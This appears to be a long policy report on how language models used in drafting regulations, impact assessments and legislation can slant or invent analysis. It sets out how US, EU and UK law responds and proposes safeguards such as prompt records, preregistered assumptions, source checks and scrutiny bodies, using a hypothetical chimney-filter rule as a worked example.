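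The distortion was smaller but still present when the model was asked only to improve or rewrite a paragraph the person had already written. Even an official who uses a model only for editing could publish an assessment that sounds more certain than its evidence justifies. Warning people about these distortions did not lead them to edit more, and instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the added extremity.

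### Loss of skill

Ryan Calo told NPR that legislators who depend on AI may never learn to write laws. Cary Coglianese worried that they might stop thinking problems through. Both concerns are predictions, and the results of the most closely related experiment are more hopeful, at least over a short period.

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a trial with about 100 law students. One group used AI to combine legal sources into a summary and did this 50 to 70 percent better than the other group. Everyone then analysed a client's problem without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better. They may have learned from the model's work or had a better summary to build on. Because the trial used a sequence of set tasks, it cannot show how relying on a model for years affects someone.

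At the end, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Experienced legislative counsel run the same risk if they accept a model's changes to a clause that was already right.

Experience also helps people resist bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar advantage for more senior trainees, though only 20 took part.

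If drafting works the same way, a new lawyer who mostly approves model-written clauses would not get the practice needed to judge them. That would add to the House drafting office's shortage of experienced attorneys. Fixing model-written bills could be good training, but only if the new lawyers find the faults themselves and an experienced lawyer has time to tell them what they missed.

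## What existing law requires of model-written rules and bills

No US statute prohibits an agency from writing a rule with a language model, and none clearly requires the agency to disclose this in the rule. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how agencies make and explain rules. If somebody sues, courts applying its requirements have a fair chance of catching a model's factual errors, but a much poorer chance of catching reasons made up after the decision. Bills face almost no review of this kind.

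### The steps a US agency must follow

The agency first publishes its proposal and the main evidence behind it. In *Portland Cement* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an agency may not base a rule on data that only it has seen. Courts later extended this disclosure duty to staff reports and technical studies. Crews's *Agencies, Not Courts, Should Develop Administrative Common Law for AI* considers how the duty would apply to models. An agency probably wouldn't have to disclose how a model sorted public comments, because anyone can read the comments. A model's forecast of a rule's effects is more like a staff report, so the agency might well have to publish the substance of the forecast. Making agencies publish their prompts would be a new requirement.

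If a model wrote the assessment of the filter rule, the factories would therefore probably see the forecast benefit of 12 million a year. They might not learn that an official had asked the model for the strongest case for the rule, or that the model had also produced lower estimates.

The agency must then consider the public's comments and answer the significant ones. It can work from summaries, but Ascher and Lewis point out in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the D.C. Circuit has warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may break the law. They doubt that the DOGE plan allowed enough time for review, at about a hundredth of a second per comment. In practice, a challenger would have to show that the agency had missed something important. An engineer who had warned that the filters catch fire could do this easily if the final rule never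 mentioned fire. It would be harder if a model had written a smooth paragraph dismissing the warning, even if no official had thought about it. Skerry quotes the lawyer Tara Aida's concern that the APA treats "the written word as a proxy for intellectual engagement".

Some repeals may skip notice and comment. The Administrative Procedure Act allows this when an agency has "good cause", and in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use this exception, where it applies, to repeal rules they consider unlawful.

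Once the rule is final, anyone it harms can ask a court to strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), the Reagan administration had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, reasoning that carmakers would fit belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court rejected the repeal because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Under *State Farm*, a rule is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to be a matter of expert judgement.

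Ascher and Lewis argue that language models are prone to these errors. A fabricated study would leave the benefits of the filters without evidence, and a model that omitted older chimneys would miss an important aspect of the problem. A prompt can also introduce a factor the law forbids. The Clean Air Act does not let EPA consider cost when it sets national air quality standards, so a model prompted to flag every provision with high private costs, as HUD's SweetREX was, would apply the wrong test to those standards.

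A small error does not necessarily invalidate a rule, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to consider whether the error caused harm. A court would probably uphold a rule despite a wrong page number in a citation, but probably not if the rule's entire estimated benefit came from an invented study.

### Reasons written after the decision

Courts also judge an agency only on the reasons it gave when it acted. This rule comes from *Chenery* (1943), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The commission had relied on court decisions that did not support its order, and the Supreme Court refused to uphold the order on other grounds. But the commission then reached the same result with a new explanation, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

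*Chenery* prevents an agency's lawyers from inventing reasons in court, but it does little to stop officials from inventing them before publication. Suppose an agency head decides on Monday to repeal the filter rule. On Tuesday a model writes 60 pages of reasons, an official approves them, and the agency publishes them with the proposal. After the comment period, the model answers the objections, and the agency issues the repeal. The agency has satisfied *Chenery* because every reason appears in the final rule, even though none of them influenced Monday's decision.

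Even before language models, agencies could decide on a rule first and justify it later. According to a post on Notice & Comment, they do most of the work of settling a rule before they take comments, then use the final version to protect it from lawsuits. But writing the justification used to take economists and lawyers months, during which they might discover that the rule was a bad idea. A model can supply the text without anyone doing that work. It also makes losing in court less of a setback, since an agency can quickly draft a better explanation for the same decision.

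Courts can sometimes look behind an agency's published reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's claim that it was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question from the start and had looked for another department to request it. The Court called the stated reason "contrived". Ascher and Lewis think an agency that rubber-stamped a model's reasons would risk the same finding.

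That case was unusual, because judges normally look only at the agency's official record and don't question officials about their thinking. The Court also accepted that officials may come to office with policy preferences and have reasons they don't state. A prompt to "write reasons for repealing this rule" would be useful evidence, especially if it was dated, but it might only show that an official had asked for a first draft. To use it, challengers would also have to know it exists.

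An official's closed mind is even harder to prove. Ascher and Lewis know of no case that has met the legal standard for disqualifying an official who prejudged a rule. They suggest that models might change this, since a prompt can prevent a model from accepting objections. But the official could still read an objection and act on it, so a court would probably consider whether the official had prejudged the rule, rather than whether the model could accept objections.

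### Disagreement over how strict courts should be

In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) found "no intrinsic legal barriers" to US agencies using AI, provided officials take care. They point out that human decisions also have hidden causes, and nobody expects officials to explain everything that went on in their heads. An agency could probably satisfy a court by explaining in general terms how its system works and what data it uses, because judges already defer to agencies on complicated mathematics. On this view, officials should ask whether a system does the job better than people do.

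This answers a complaint by Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, who told Government Executive that courts may be unable to review reasoning inside a "black box". It is less convincing as a defence of model-written rules. Coglianese and Lai wrote before ChatGPT, about systems whose goals people must state with mathematical precision, such as software that predicts which factories are breaking pollution rules. They relied on this precision to argue that automated rulemaking would make government more accountable, but SweetREX's instructions included vague terms such as "undue burdens". Coglianese and Lai also thought automation needed plenty of data on similar past cases, and there is very little such data on the effects of regulation. They expected more controversy when a system's answer stands unless a person overrides it, as it did in SweetREX.

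Ascher and Lewis, of the legal policy group Governing for Impact, want courts to require a minimum of human involvement. They draw on older cases about mathematical models, in which agencies had to explain a model's assumptions and defend any part that someone challenged. In one such case, the D.C. Circuit held that responsibility for a policy must remain "with the agency rather than the computer". An agency using a language model would likewise have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it trusted the results.

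It is unclear how far this comparison holds. If a model finds a published study and an economist checks it, the agency can defend the study, and how the model found it hardly matters. If the figure of 12 million comes only from patterns in the model's training data, the agency can point only to those patterns. It may not even be able to describe the training, because, according to another post on Notice & Comment, the rules for buying commercial products are poorly suited to getting that information from vendors.

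Ascher and Lewis concede that the rubber-stamping they fear from agencies may never happen. They also leave open what the law requires when officials do substantial work on a model's draft. In Tech Policy Press, Ascher called the arguments against rubber-stamping "reasonable—albeit untested".

In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude propose a test for these intermediate cases. A court would look more closely when Congress had left the agency more value judgements to make, when a model had done more of the substantive work, and when the rule affected people's rights or safety. Summarising documents for an expert would receive little scrutiny, while drafting a new rule from the comments and past rules would receive a lot. A court would examine the filter rule closely if a model had drafted it under a broad instruction from Congress to protect health. It could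 apply less scrutiny if Congress had specified the filter and staff had used a model only to find old test results.

The test is sensible in outline but hard to apply. It assigns no weights to its three factors, and courts usually give agencies more freedom, not less, when Congress has granted broad discretion. It may also rely too heavily on summaries, which can leave out a serious objection such as the fire risk.

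Crews opposes asking judges for any new requirements. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that courts generally may not impose procedures on agencies beyond those in the law, and it has since rejected a requirement that officials keep an open mind. Before joining the Court, Brett Kavanaugh wrote that *Portland Cement* was inconsistent with the APA's text. Crews warns that asking courts to extend that case's disclosure duty to prompts could lead the justices to abolish it. He would let agencies develop their own practices, with advice from a federal body that studies administrative procedure, and have courts enforce those practices once they become customary. The usual 30-day minimum comment period developed this way.

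This is a serious warning about tactics, but customs take years to form, and agencies that would rather hide their prompts would help shape those customs. Ascher suggests a more modest step in a separate post on Notice & Comment. People commenting on a rule can ask whether the agency used AI and argue that it should disclose this. The agency would probably have to give a reasoned reply, but it could still refuse to disclose.

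### Lawsuits over prompts and outputs

Several groups have sought the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which normally requires a reply within 20 working days. Democracy Forward, where Orbea and Froude work, has sued HUD, OPM (the federal personnel office), the General Services Administration and the Office of Management and Budget for their instructions to staff and everything they put into or got out of AI systems when analysing comments or repealing rules. In January 2026 the four agencies admitted that they had not decided on the requests when the group sued, but denied breaking the law and argued that some records might be exempt (U.S. Office of Personnel Management, 2026). The group has also sued HUD and the State Department over a wider range of AI uses.

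Student Defense, which represents students, sued the Education Department in October 2025 for records on its use of AI in rulemaking (Student Defense, 2025). The department then failed to answer five more requests, two of them on rulemaking, and Student Defense went back to court in June 2026 (Student Defense, 2026).

These lawsuits could establish whether the public may see a prompt, but they wouldn't settle whether a rule is lawful. The question of public access was still open in September 2026. In an article excerpted in Reason's *Are the Government’s Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026), the media lawyer Steve Zansberg wrote that no court had published a decision applying a federal or state records law to officials' conversations with chatbots.

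HUD relies on the exemption for internal deliberations, which exists so that staff can speak frankly without fearing for their careers. That reason fits an official's memo to a colleague better than an instruction to a model. But a prompt can reveal what the official was thinking, so HUD's argument isn't frivolous. Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that the exemption is optional and fears that it could hide any policy that involved a model.

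State and local records have been easier to obtain. Reporters in Washington state used the state's public records law to show that half of a letter the mayor of Bellingham wrote to request money for a Native American tribe came word for word from ChatGPT. The Texas transportation department also released its employees' conversations with the chatbot, but Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's conversations.

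People can use a right to see records only if agencies keep those records. Zansberg thinks the law should generally treat prompts and outputs used for public business as public records. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that federal law covers fewer of them. They warn that agencies can avoid oversight by not creating records of what they ask AI systems to do.

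### The nearest court ruling

No court appears to have ruled on a regulation written by a language model. The closest case involves humanities grants that DOGE staff used ChatGPT to screen for links to diversity programmes. In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon held that cancelling more than 1,400 of these grants was unlawful and permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that she found violations of free speech and equal protection. She also found that DOGE officials had made decisions without legal authority, according to SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*.

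A federal judge held that using ChatGPT did not excuse the government's unconstitutional conduct. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* quotes the judge describing ChatGPT as the government's "chosen instrument". An agency that published a rule based on a model's mistake could expect a similar ruling.

In other respects the case is a poor guide to rulemaking. Most rules, including one on chimney filters, don't single people out for their opinions or identity. The plaintiffs also had better evidence than most challengers to a rule could get, because the DOGE staff had to answer questions under oath and admitted using ChatGPT to choose grants. The plaintiffs' claim most like a challenge to a rule was that the government acted arbitrarily by cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York,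 2026). The court reportedly based its decision on the constitutional violations and the lack of authority.

### Why courts seldom ask how a bill was written

The APA does not apply to Congress. A legislature can pass a bill without publishing evidence, answering comments or giving reasons, and courts mostly review what the resulting law does. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that ordinary economic legislation may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", a defense that would probably fail if an agency used it for a rule.

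Courts are reluctant to examine what happened inside a legislature. In *Marshall Field v. Clark* (1892), importers claimed that a tariff law was invalid because the version the president signed left out a section that both houses had passed. The Supreme Court treated the presiding officers' signatures as conclusive proof of what Congress had passed. The Court wanted to respect an equal branch of government and to avoid making every law's validity depend on how well a legislature kept its records.

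A law that a model wrote is as valid as one written by legislative counsel, a lobbyist or an intern. If it excludes Puerto Rico by mistake, the usual remedy is to pass another law. Courts examine motives when someone claims that a legislature meant to discriminate, for example by race, and a staff member's prompt could then become important evidence.

### California's proposed limit

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce an amendment to the state constitution on 7 December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. NPR reports that it would need two-thirds support in each house and then voter approval. Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws, but a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it. Krell did not explain who would determine whether that had happened, or how.

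It would be very hard to prove that a model, rather than a person, decided what a law says. Suppose a legislator asks a model to draft a bill on energy drinks, and the model sets the caffeine limit at 150 milligrams per litre. Counsel tidies the wording, a committee holds a hearing where nobody mentions the limit, and both houses pass the bill. If those votes count as a human decision, an amendment requiring human decisions would never invalidate any law. If they don't, opponents could challenge a whole law over one provision that nobody had discussed.

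The water meter ordinance in Porto Alegre shows the same difficulty. The councillors did not know that ChatGPT had written it, but they chose to pass it. They might have given no more thought to an ordinance copied from a lobbyist, and Krell's amendment would not cover that case.

To enforce a ban on replacing legislators' judgement with AI, challengers would need evidence of what legislators and their staff had typed into a model, and California's courts have traditionally refused to examine how a properly signed bill was made. An amendment could override that tradition, but only if it said so clearly. Legislators worried about lawsuits might stop disclosing their use of AI. Ryan Calo told NPR that such a ban needs to be precise about what it forbids and whom it covers. A duty to disclose would be easier to enforce, because a court could establish whether someone used a model without deciding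 how much thought anyone had given the bill.

The proposal does respond to a real public concern. In October, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, faced criticism after citing Google's Gemini to support letting the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings. Cary Coglianese summarised the objection as "We elected a president, not an algorithm", and thought Americans might feel the same way.

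### European law and guidance for parliaments

The EU's AI Act does not list legislative drafting or impact assessment among its high-risk uses, which carry the strictest duties. It does list systems that help judges interpret the law and apply it to a case, so a tool for interpreting statutes in court faces tighter rules than one a ministry uses to draft them. The Act also requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. This could cover a published impact assessment, but the duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A government department could easily meet both conditions, even with a superficial review.

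EU courts can examine legislation more closely than American courts can. The EU treaties require laws to state their reasons, and the Court of Justice checks whether the legislators had enough information. But in a 2019 firearms case, the court accepted that legislators may sometimes proceed without an impact assessment, so a badly written assessment would not necessarily invalidate a law.

In the United Kingdom, the Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, which rules out a challenge to how members prepared an act. Judges can, however, review regulations made by ministers. When the law requires a minister to consult, the consultation must take place while the proposal is still at a formative stage, and the minister must conscientiously consider the responses. Courts applying this test examine directly whether the decision was still open, which they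 do not do under *Chenery*. A minister who had announced the filter rule before consulting would be vulnerable to challenge however good the model's summary of the responses was, but a challenge might fail if the minister had decided privately.

Official guidance is broader than the law but weaker. The UK government's 2025 *AI Playbook* tells officials to keep meaningful human control over AI systems, and central departments are expected to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. It is unclear whether a chatbot that drafts one section of an assessment would count as such a tool. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, a global organisation of national parliaments, issued guidelines in 2024 that recommend human oversight, risk assessment and training. The guidelines are voluntary, and a parliament that adopts them still has to decide whether its members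 must disclose that a model wrote their bill.

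## Oversight measures matched to each failure

Courts will catch only some of the ways a model can slant or pad an assessment, so campaigners, researchers and official advisers have proposed further safeguards. Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from experiments in other fields, not from trials in government.

Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Because agencies use it anyway, Skerry sets eleven conditions in the group's memo. Among other things, agencies would have to disclose which AI they used and how, test it before and during use, have people verify its work, publish reports comparing it with human alternatives, and consult federal workers and their unions.

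Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, accept that language models can improve policymaking. Their paper, *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, offers five principles: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. It reports no test of whether following them improves policy.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has been more cautious about what the tools should do. ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023) encourages agencies to use software to find outdated or redundant rules and wrong cross-references. ACUS deliberately left out using software to choose which rules to change or eliminate, because the risks and benefits were still unclear. Two years later, HUD's SweetREX was making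 those choices. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) includes advice on writing preambles, the published explanations that accompany US rules, but does not mention drafting by AI. In April, ACUS sought consultants for a study of how agencies process public comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026).

### A record of what officials asked

An agency could publish the name and version of the model it used with each rule, along with every prompt, answer and draft. Dated prompts would help reveal post-hoc justification, since they would show whether an official asked for reasons to repeal a rule before anyone had studied it. They would also show how many analyses the agency ran but left out.

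*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system an agency relies on. It would describe the system's role, data, measured performance, known weaknesses and changes over time, and name the officials responsible. The dossier would join the official record of a rule, so anyone challenging the rule in court could point to gaps in the dossier. If a vendor claimed trade secrecy, a judge could let the challengers' experts see the material in confidence.

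Most of the dossier, however, describes the system rather than what an official asked it to do. A department could have an excellent dossier for a well-tested model and still have asked it for "the strongest case for the filter rule". The record therefore also needs the prompts used for each rule. Bertran and colleagues found that even an AI auditor can catch many slanted analyses when it has a full record.

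Caputo would also require agencies to give notice and explain the effects when a new version of a model materially changes results. Whether the conclusion changes would be a better test of this than a fixed percentage, because a small change can reverse the conclusion. If the filters cost 115 million, the discount rate is 3 percent and a new version lowers the annual benefit from 12 million to 11.5 million, the benefit falls by only about 4 percent, but a gain of 4.4 million becomes a small loss.

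Keeping these records takes little effort, but somebody has to read them. Officials may also be less frank if they expect the press to report their prompts, or they may try out awkward questions on a private account first. The safeguard becomes a formality if an agency publishes thousands of pages that nobody can search, or discloses only that AI assisted. Fourie and colleagues suggest fuller disclosure as a model's role moves from improving the language to contributing substance. They disclose that a model drafted their summary table and helped to collect and synthesise sources and to critique and edit the text. That is enough for a short policy brief, but the factories could not learn from such a statement whether an official had requested a favourable result. An automatic count of the analyses run would help more, because a reader who learns that a department ran 40 and published one can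 ask for the other 39.

### Assumptions before results

A department can make it harder to slant an assessment by settling its assumptions before it runs any analysis. For the filter rule, officials would write down the baseline, the discount rates, the options, the source of each cost and the results that would count against the rule. They could change an assumption later, but would have to publish the date and the reason. An analyst who saw a loss at a 7 percent discount rate could not drop that rate without disclosing the change.

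Choosing the test in advance would also stop a model from searching until it finds a "significant" result in data that contain no real effect. But officials have to specify the methods as well as the question, because Bertran and colleagues' agents reached different conclusions even when told exactly what to estimate.

Registering assumptions before the analysis takes a few days of argument, when officials know least about the problem. It is also easy to fake, because an official could run the analysis privately, see which assumptions favour the rule and then register those. A scrutiny body could reduce this risk by setting the assumptions that all departments share, such as discount rates, but it could not do so for those specific to one rule, such as the cost of a chimney filter.

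### Both sides, and every defensible analysis

The department would then publish the result of every reasonable combination of assumptions, as in the eight analyses of the filter rule. It would also have the same model write the best case for and against the rule. Both measures address slant and sycophancy. Caputo proposes a similar duty for AI tools that explain rules to the public. Agencies would have to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for them, reviewers would sample the answers for balance, and anyone affected could sue over a violation.

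Two opposing briefs are more useful for finding assumptions that somebody should check than for settling a question, because together they do not make a balanced assessment. Balani and Panda found that a model asked for harsh criticism will often cast doubt on a real effect, so a minister who took a position midway between the briefs could end up doubting something well established.

Both briefs may also omit the same people, such as the workers who clean soot out of the filters, because most of the models that Spangher and colleagues tested agreed with some groups more than others. Under Fourie and colleagues' fairness principle, officials would address this by identifying whom a model has probably under-represented and getting information from elsewhere, which here could mean telephoning the union.

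Running the analyses costs little, but choosing which ones are reasonable takes longer and gives the department chances to cheat. It could write a weak opposing case or choose the analyses after seeing their results. To avoid a weak opposing case, the department could let the factories write the prompt for the brief against the rule and let the neighbours write the prompt for the brief in favour.

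### Checking every source

A reviewer would open each source the model cited, confirm that it exists and read enough to see whether it supports the claim. This is Fourie and colleagues' principle of rigour, under which everything a model produces counts as unverified until someone checks it. Software can confirm that a source exists, but a person still has to judge whether the model describes it accurately, and a real source can make an inaccurate description more persuasive.

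Skerry argues that proper checking would probably take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves. Reviewers would have to look for the model's omissions as well as its errors. A model also draws on its training data, so it could bring in junk science or material published to influence the rule.

Looking for missing evidence can take much longer than checking citations. If an assessment contains 400 checkable statements and each takes six minutes to check, the whole job takes 40 hours. A search for missing studies has no natural end. A department can shorten that search by having an expert choose the sources first and telling the model to use only those, but this gives up some of the time the model would have saved.

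A reviewer under pressure may tick 400 boxes without opening the documents. The department could test for this by planting ten false statements in the draft while someone else keeps a list of them. If the reviewer found only six, real errors would probably be getting through too. The department would use the list to remove the other four before publication.

### A scrutiny body that can block a rule

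Better documents do not help if a minister can ignore them. A scrutiny body could address late or unread assessments if it had the power to block a rule until the department supplied the missing analysis. The law could leave policy to elected politicians by letting the body block a rule only for inadequate evidence and letting ministers override a block if they publish their reasons.

In Britain such a power would rarely block a rule permanently, because departments usually improve a failing assessment enough to pass. It would mainly make departments submit assessments earlier and answer criticism. It would also cause delay and give lobbyists another office to influence.

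The body would need its own AI tools. For security reasons, the Regulatory Policy Committee uses only tools authorised by the Department for Business and Trade, which sponsors the committee and submits assessments to it for review. If the committee and the department used the same model, they could miss the same errors. The committee also worries that giving departments informal AI feedback would create expectations about its formal opinion, and a department whose draft had passed the committee's software would complain if it then received a red rating.

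An independent body with this power would be harder to create in the United States. Caputo reports that in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's 90-year-old ability to protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the President. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, but in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Court held that its head could not exercise executive power. The office could still publish objections for judges and the public to use.

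Caputo would give the courts a larger role. Judges would presume that the technical parts of an agency's decision were reasonable if the agency had tested and documented its AI system and independent auditors had confirmed this. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw. The presumption would give agencies a reason to pay for testing, but it could also protect a slanted assessment, because the auditors would have approved the model and not the question an official asked it.

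### Matching volume to review capacity

Each of these checks takes somebody's time, and a model can produce drafts faster than people can review them. A government could therefore limit how many rules it issues:

most rules per year = reviewers' hours per year ÷ hours needed for a careful review

With 1,800 hours available and 60 hours for each review, the limit is 30 rules. If there were no limit and departments submitted 100 rules, each rule would get 18 hours of review.

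Caputo expects oversight costs to grow more slowly than the number of decisions, because agencies can reuse tests of an AI system. This is convincing for a system that decides thousands of benefit claims by the same criteria, but less so for impact assessments, since testing a system on the filter rule reveals little about whether the cost data for the next rule are sound.

A limit based on review capacity would delay good rules and sensible repeals along with bad ones. A government that dislikes regulation could also easily stop it by dismissing the reviewers. Departments could evade the limit by combining ten rules into one package, like the European Commission's omnibus proposals, so the limit should apply to the hours of review a package needs. Legislatures can limit volume more directly. Colorado's generally allows each member five bills a session.

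### An official who can defend the reasoning

Fourie and colleagues want a named person to be accountable for every decision a model contributes to, and want institutions to remain able to do the work without one. A demanding version of this would require the official to answer questions in person, without access to a model. An economist from the scrutiny body might ask why the filters bring 12 million a year, why a subsidy would not work as well, and what evidence would have led the official to drop the rule. The body would publish a transcript.

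Questioning officials about the draft addresses automation bias, because officials who expect questions have a reason to read it. It also helps them keep up their skills. It takes a day or two of a senior person's time. That person should be whoever actually chose the policy, or departments will send a junior official to take the blame.

For the most important decisions, Caputo would require written reasons from the human reviewer. Agencies would also track how quickly officials approve a model's suggestions and how often they reject them. Approving a 200-page draft in ten minutes is clear evidence that nobody read it. Rejection rates are harder to interpret, because a low rate may mean the model was right, and officials who know the rate is tracked can raise it by rejecting a few harmless suggestions. A better test would be to plant errors in drafts and see whether officials catch them.

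Questioning may not reveal how an official reached a decision, because the official can use a model to rehearse the answers. The official would understand the reasoning, but might still have adopted it after making the decision. Caputo points out that explanations written by people have the same weakness. ACUS may even encourage it by suggesting that agencies explain in preambles why a choice would also be justified under different criteria. This is a prudent way to protect a rule in court, but the additional reasons may have played no part in the decision, and a model can easily produce more of them. Questions about dates and rejected options would be harder to rehearse for, since the economist could compare the answers with the record of prompts.

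A legislature could apply the same idea to bills. Legislative counsel could question a bill's sponsor before accepting the text. A sponsor who had never thought about the caffeine threshold in an energy drinks bill would then have to choose one.

### Forecasts that later data can test

"The filters will cost 100 million" is hard to test because it doesn't specify whose spending counts or what the deadline is. A testable version would be "the factories will spend between 90 and 130 million on buying and fitting filters by December 2029, according to their invoices, with 80 percent confidence". The department would store this forecast with the model's version, the baseline and the data needed for a comparison group. Careful wording matters, since few of the forecasting questions in Vivalt's study proved usable.

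Since 2014, ACUS has advised agencies to consider discussing in a rule's preamble how they will later review it. In 2026, it added that agencies should explain when a prediction rests on incomplete evidence, without overstating their certainty. Neither recommendation is binding.

Stored forecasts would show whether a department or model was overconfident. About 16 of every 20 ranges given with 80 percent confidence should contain the true figure. If the errors were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would have less than a one in a thousand chance of getting nine or fewer right out of 20. A forecaster could pass this test by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the scoring should penalise width too.

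The main cost is measurement, including smoke readings taken before the filters are installed. This safeguard usually fails because nobody does the review. A department could make that less likely by setting aside money for the review when it adopts the rule and assigning the review to another body.

### One rule from idea to publication

Suppose a minister wants 100 factories to fit filters. Before announcing anything, the minister names a director to answer for the rule, and the scrutiny body confirms that it has 60 hours free. The director records two discount rates, two levels of benefit and two total costs. The lower cost is 100 million, based on a supplier's price of 1 million per factory, and the higher is 115 million, in case older chimneys need extra work.

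The model writes its two briefs and runs the eight analyses, three of which favour the rule. The agency's system logs every prompt. A reviewer checks the sources and removes a real study that concerns a different kind of smoke. The remaining evidence is enough to support the benefit of 12 million a year.

The scrutiny body then questions the director, who cannot say how many factories have old chimneys. The model's brief against the rule had mentioned the problem, but no document the model could search contained the number. The body blocks the proposal, and the department sends an engineer, who finds 20 old chimneys that would each cost 1.75 million to adapt. All 20 are far from any town, so filters on them would provide only 0.6 million of the 12 million in annual benefits.

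The total cost is therefore 115 million, and the original rule looks poor. The visits also suggest a new option, exempting the 20 old factories.

| Net present value, in millions | At 3 percent | At 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 factories, full benefits | +4.4 | −19.7 |
| All 100 factories, 90 percent of benefits | −7.5 | −29.2 |
| 80 newer factories, full benefits | +33.5 | +10.5 |
| 80 newer factories, 90 percent of benefits | +22.1 | +1.5 |

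The narrower rule is worthwhile in all four analyses. The minister could still include the old factories, but would have to defend spending 35 million to protect the few people who live near them.

During the comment period, an engineer warns that the filter can catch fire at high temperatures. The model groups this comment with others about cost, but the director finds it in a sample of original comments and adds a temperature limit. Meanwhile, the vendor releases a new version of the model, which lowers the estimated annual benefit of the narrower rule from 11.4 million to 11.1 million. The result stays positive at both rates, so the department reports the change and continues.

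The department publishes the rule with its prompts, all the analyses, the transcript and a forecast that the 80 factories will spend between 70 and 95 million. It also pays for smoke readings and health data near similar factories in a neighbouring country, because the exempt factories are older and more remote and would make a poor comparison group.

The safeguards worked here because the scrutiny body asked a question the director could not answer. If its questions had been weaker, the department could have completed every step and still published the original rule.

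### Whether the safeguards would cancel the gain in speed

Suppose the filter rule would take officials 2,000 hours without a model and 400 with one. The safeguards might add 180 hours, including 60 for the scrutiny body's review and 40 for checking sources, and the engineer's visits might add another 160. The total would be 740 hours, 63 percent less than without a model. That is far longer than the 20 minutes needed to generate a draft, but much of the extra time goes on work that a good assessment needs anyway.

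Skipping the checks can also waste time. According to Lee, former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions taken with AI. An agency that loses in court may have to start over, while firms wait to learn whether they need to buy filters.

The objection is stronger against all the safeguards together. Caputo argues that earlier reforms each made some decisions easier to review, but together made government slow and hard to understand. Changing one number in the US air quality standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. Eight new safeguards could add another layer of procedure, and opponents of a rule could sue over a missing prompt as readily as over a bad forecast.

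Governments can match the safeguards to the degree of delegation. An official who asks a model to correct grammar might only need to disclose it, while one who asks it to set the baseline or recommend an option would need to apply the full set of safeguards. This would give departments a reason to describe analysis as editing, so reviewers should compare a sample of these descriptions with the logs of model use.

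### Whether models face a higher standard than people

Officials have long chosen convenient assumptions and written their reasons after deciding, mostly without publishing their notes or being questioned about them. Caputo argues that how often models invent things should be compared with how often people doing the same work make false statements, which is probably more often than most people expect. Skerry would delay the use of AI until its risks are minimal, but human analysis has never had to meet that standard.

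The fairest approach is to apply most of the safeguards to every assessment, because fixed assumptions, alternative analyses, source checks and stored forecasts would improve an assessment whoever wrote it. A department could run the same source check on assessments written without a model and publish both error rates. That would also satisfy Skerry's condition that agencies compare AI with human alternatives.

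There are still some reasons to treat models differently from economists. If twenty agencies use the same model, the same mistake is more likely to appear in all their assessments than if twenty economists had written them. A model can also produce a hundred versions of an analysis in an afternoon, which an economist cannot, so limiting the number of versions and counting the discarded ones matter much more when a model does the work.
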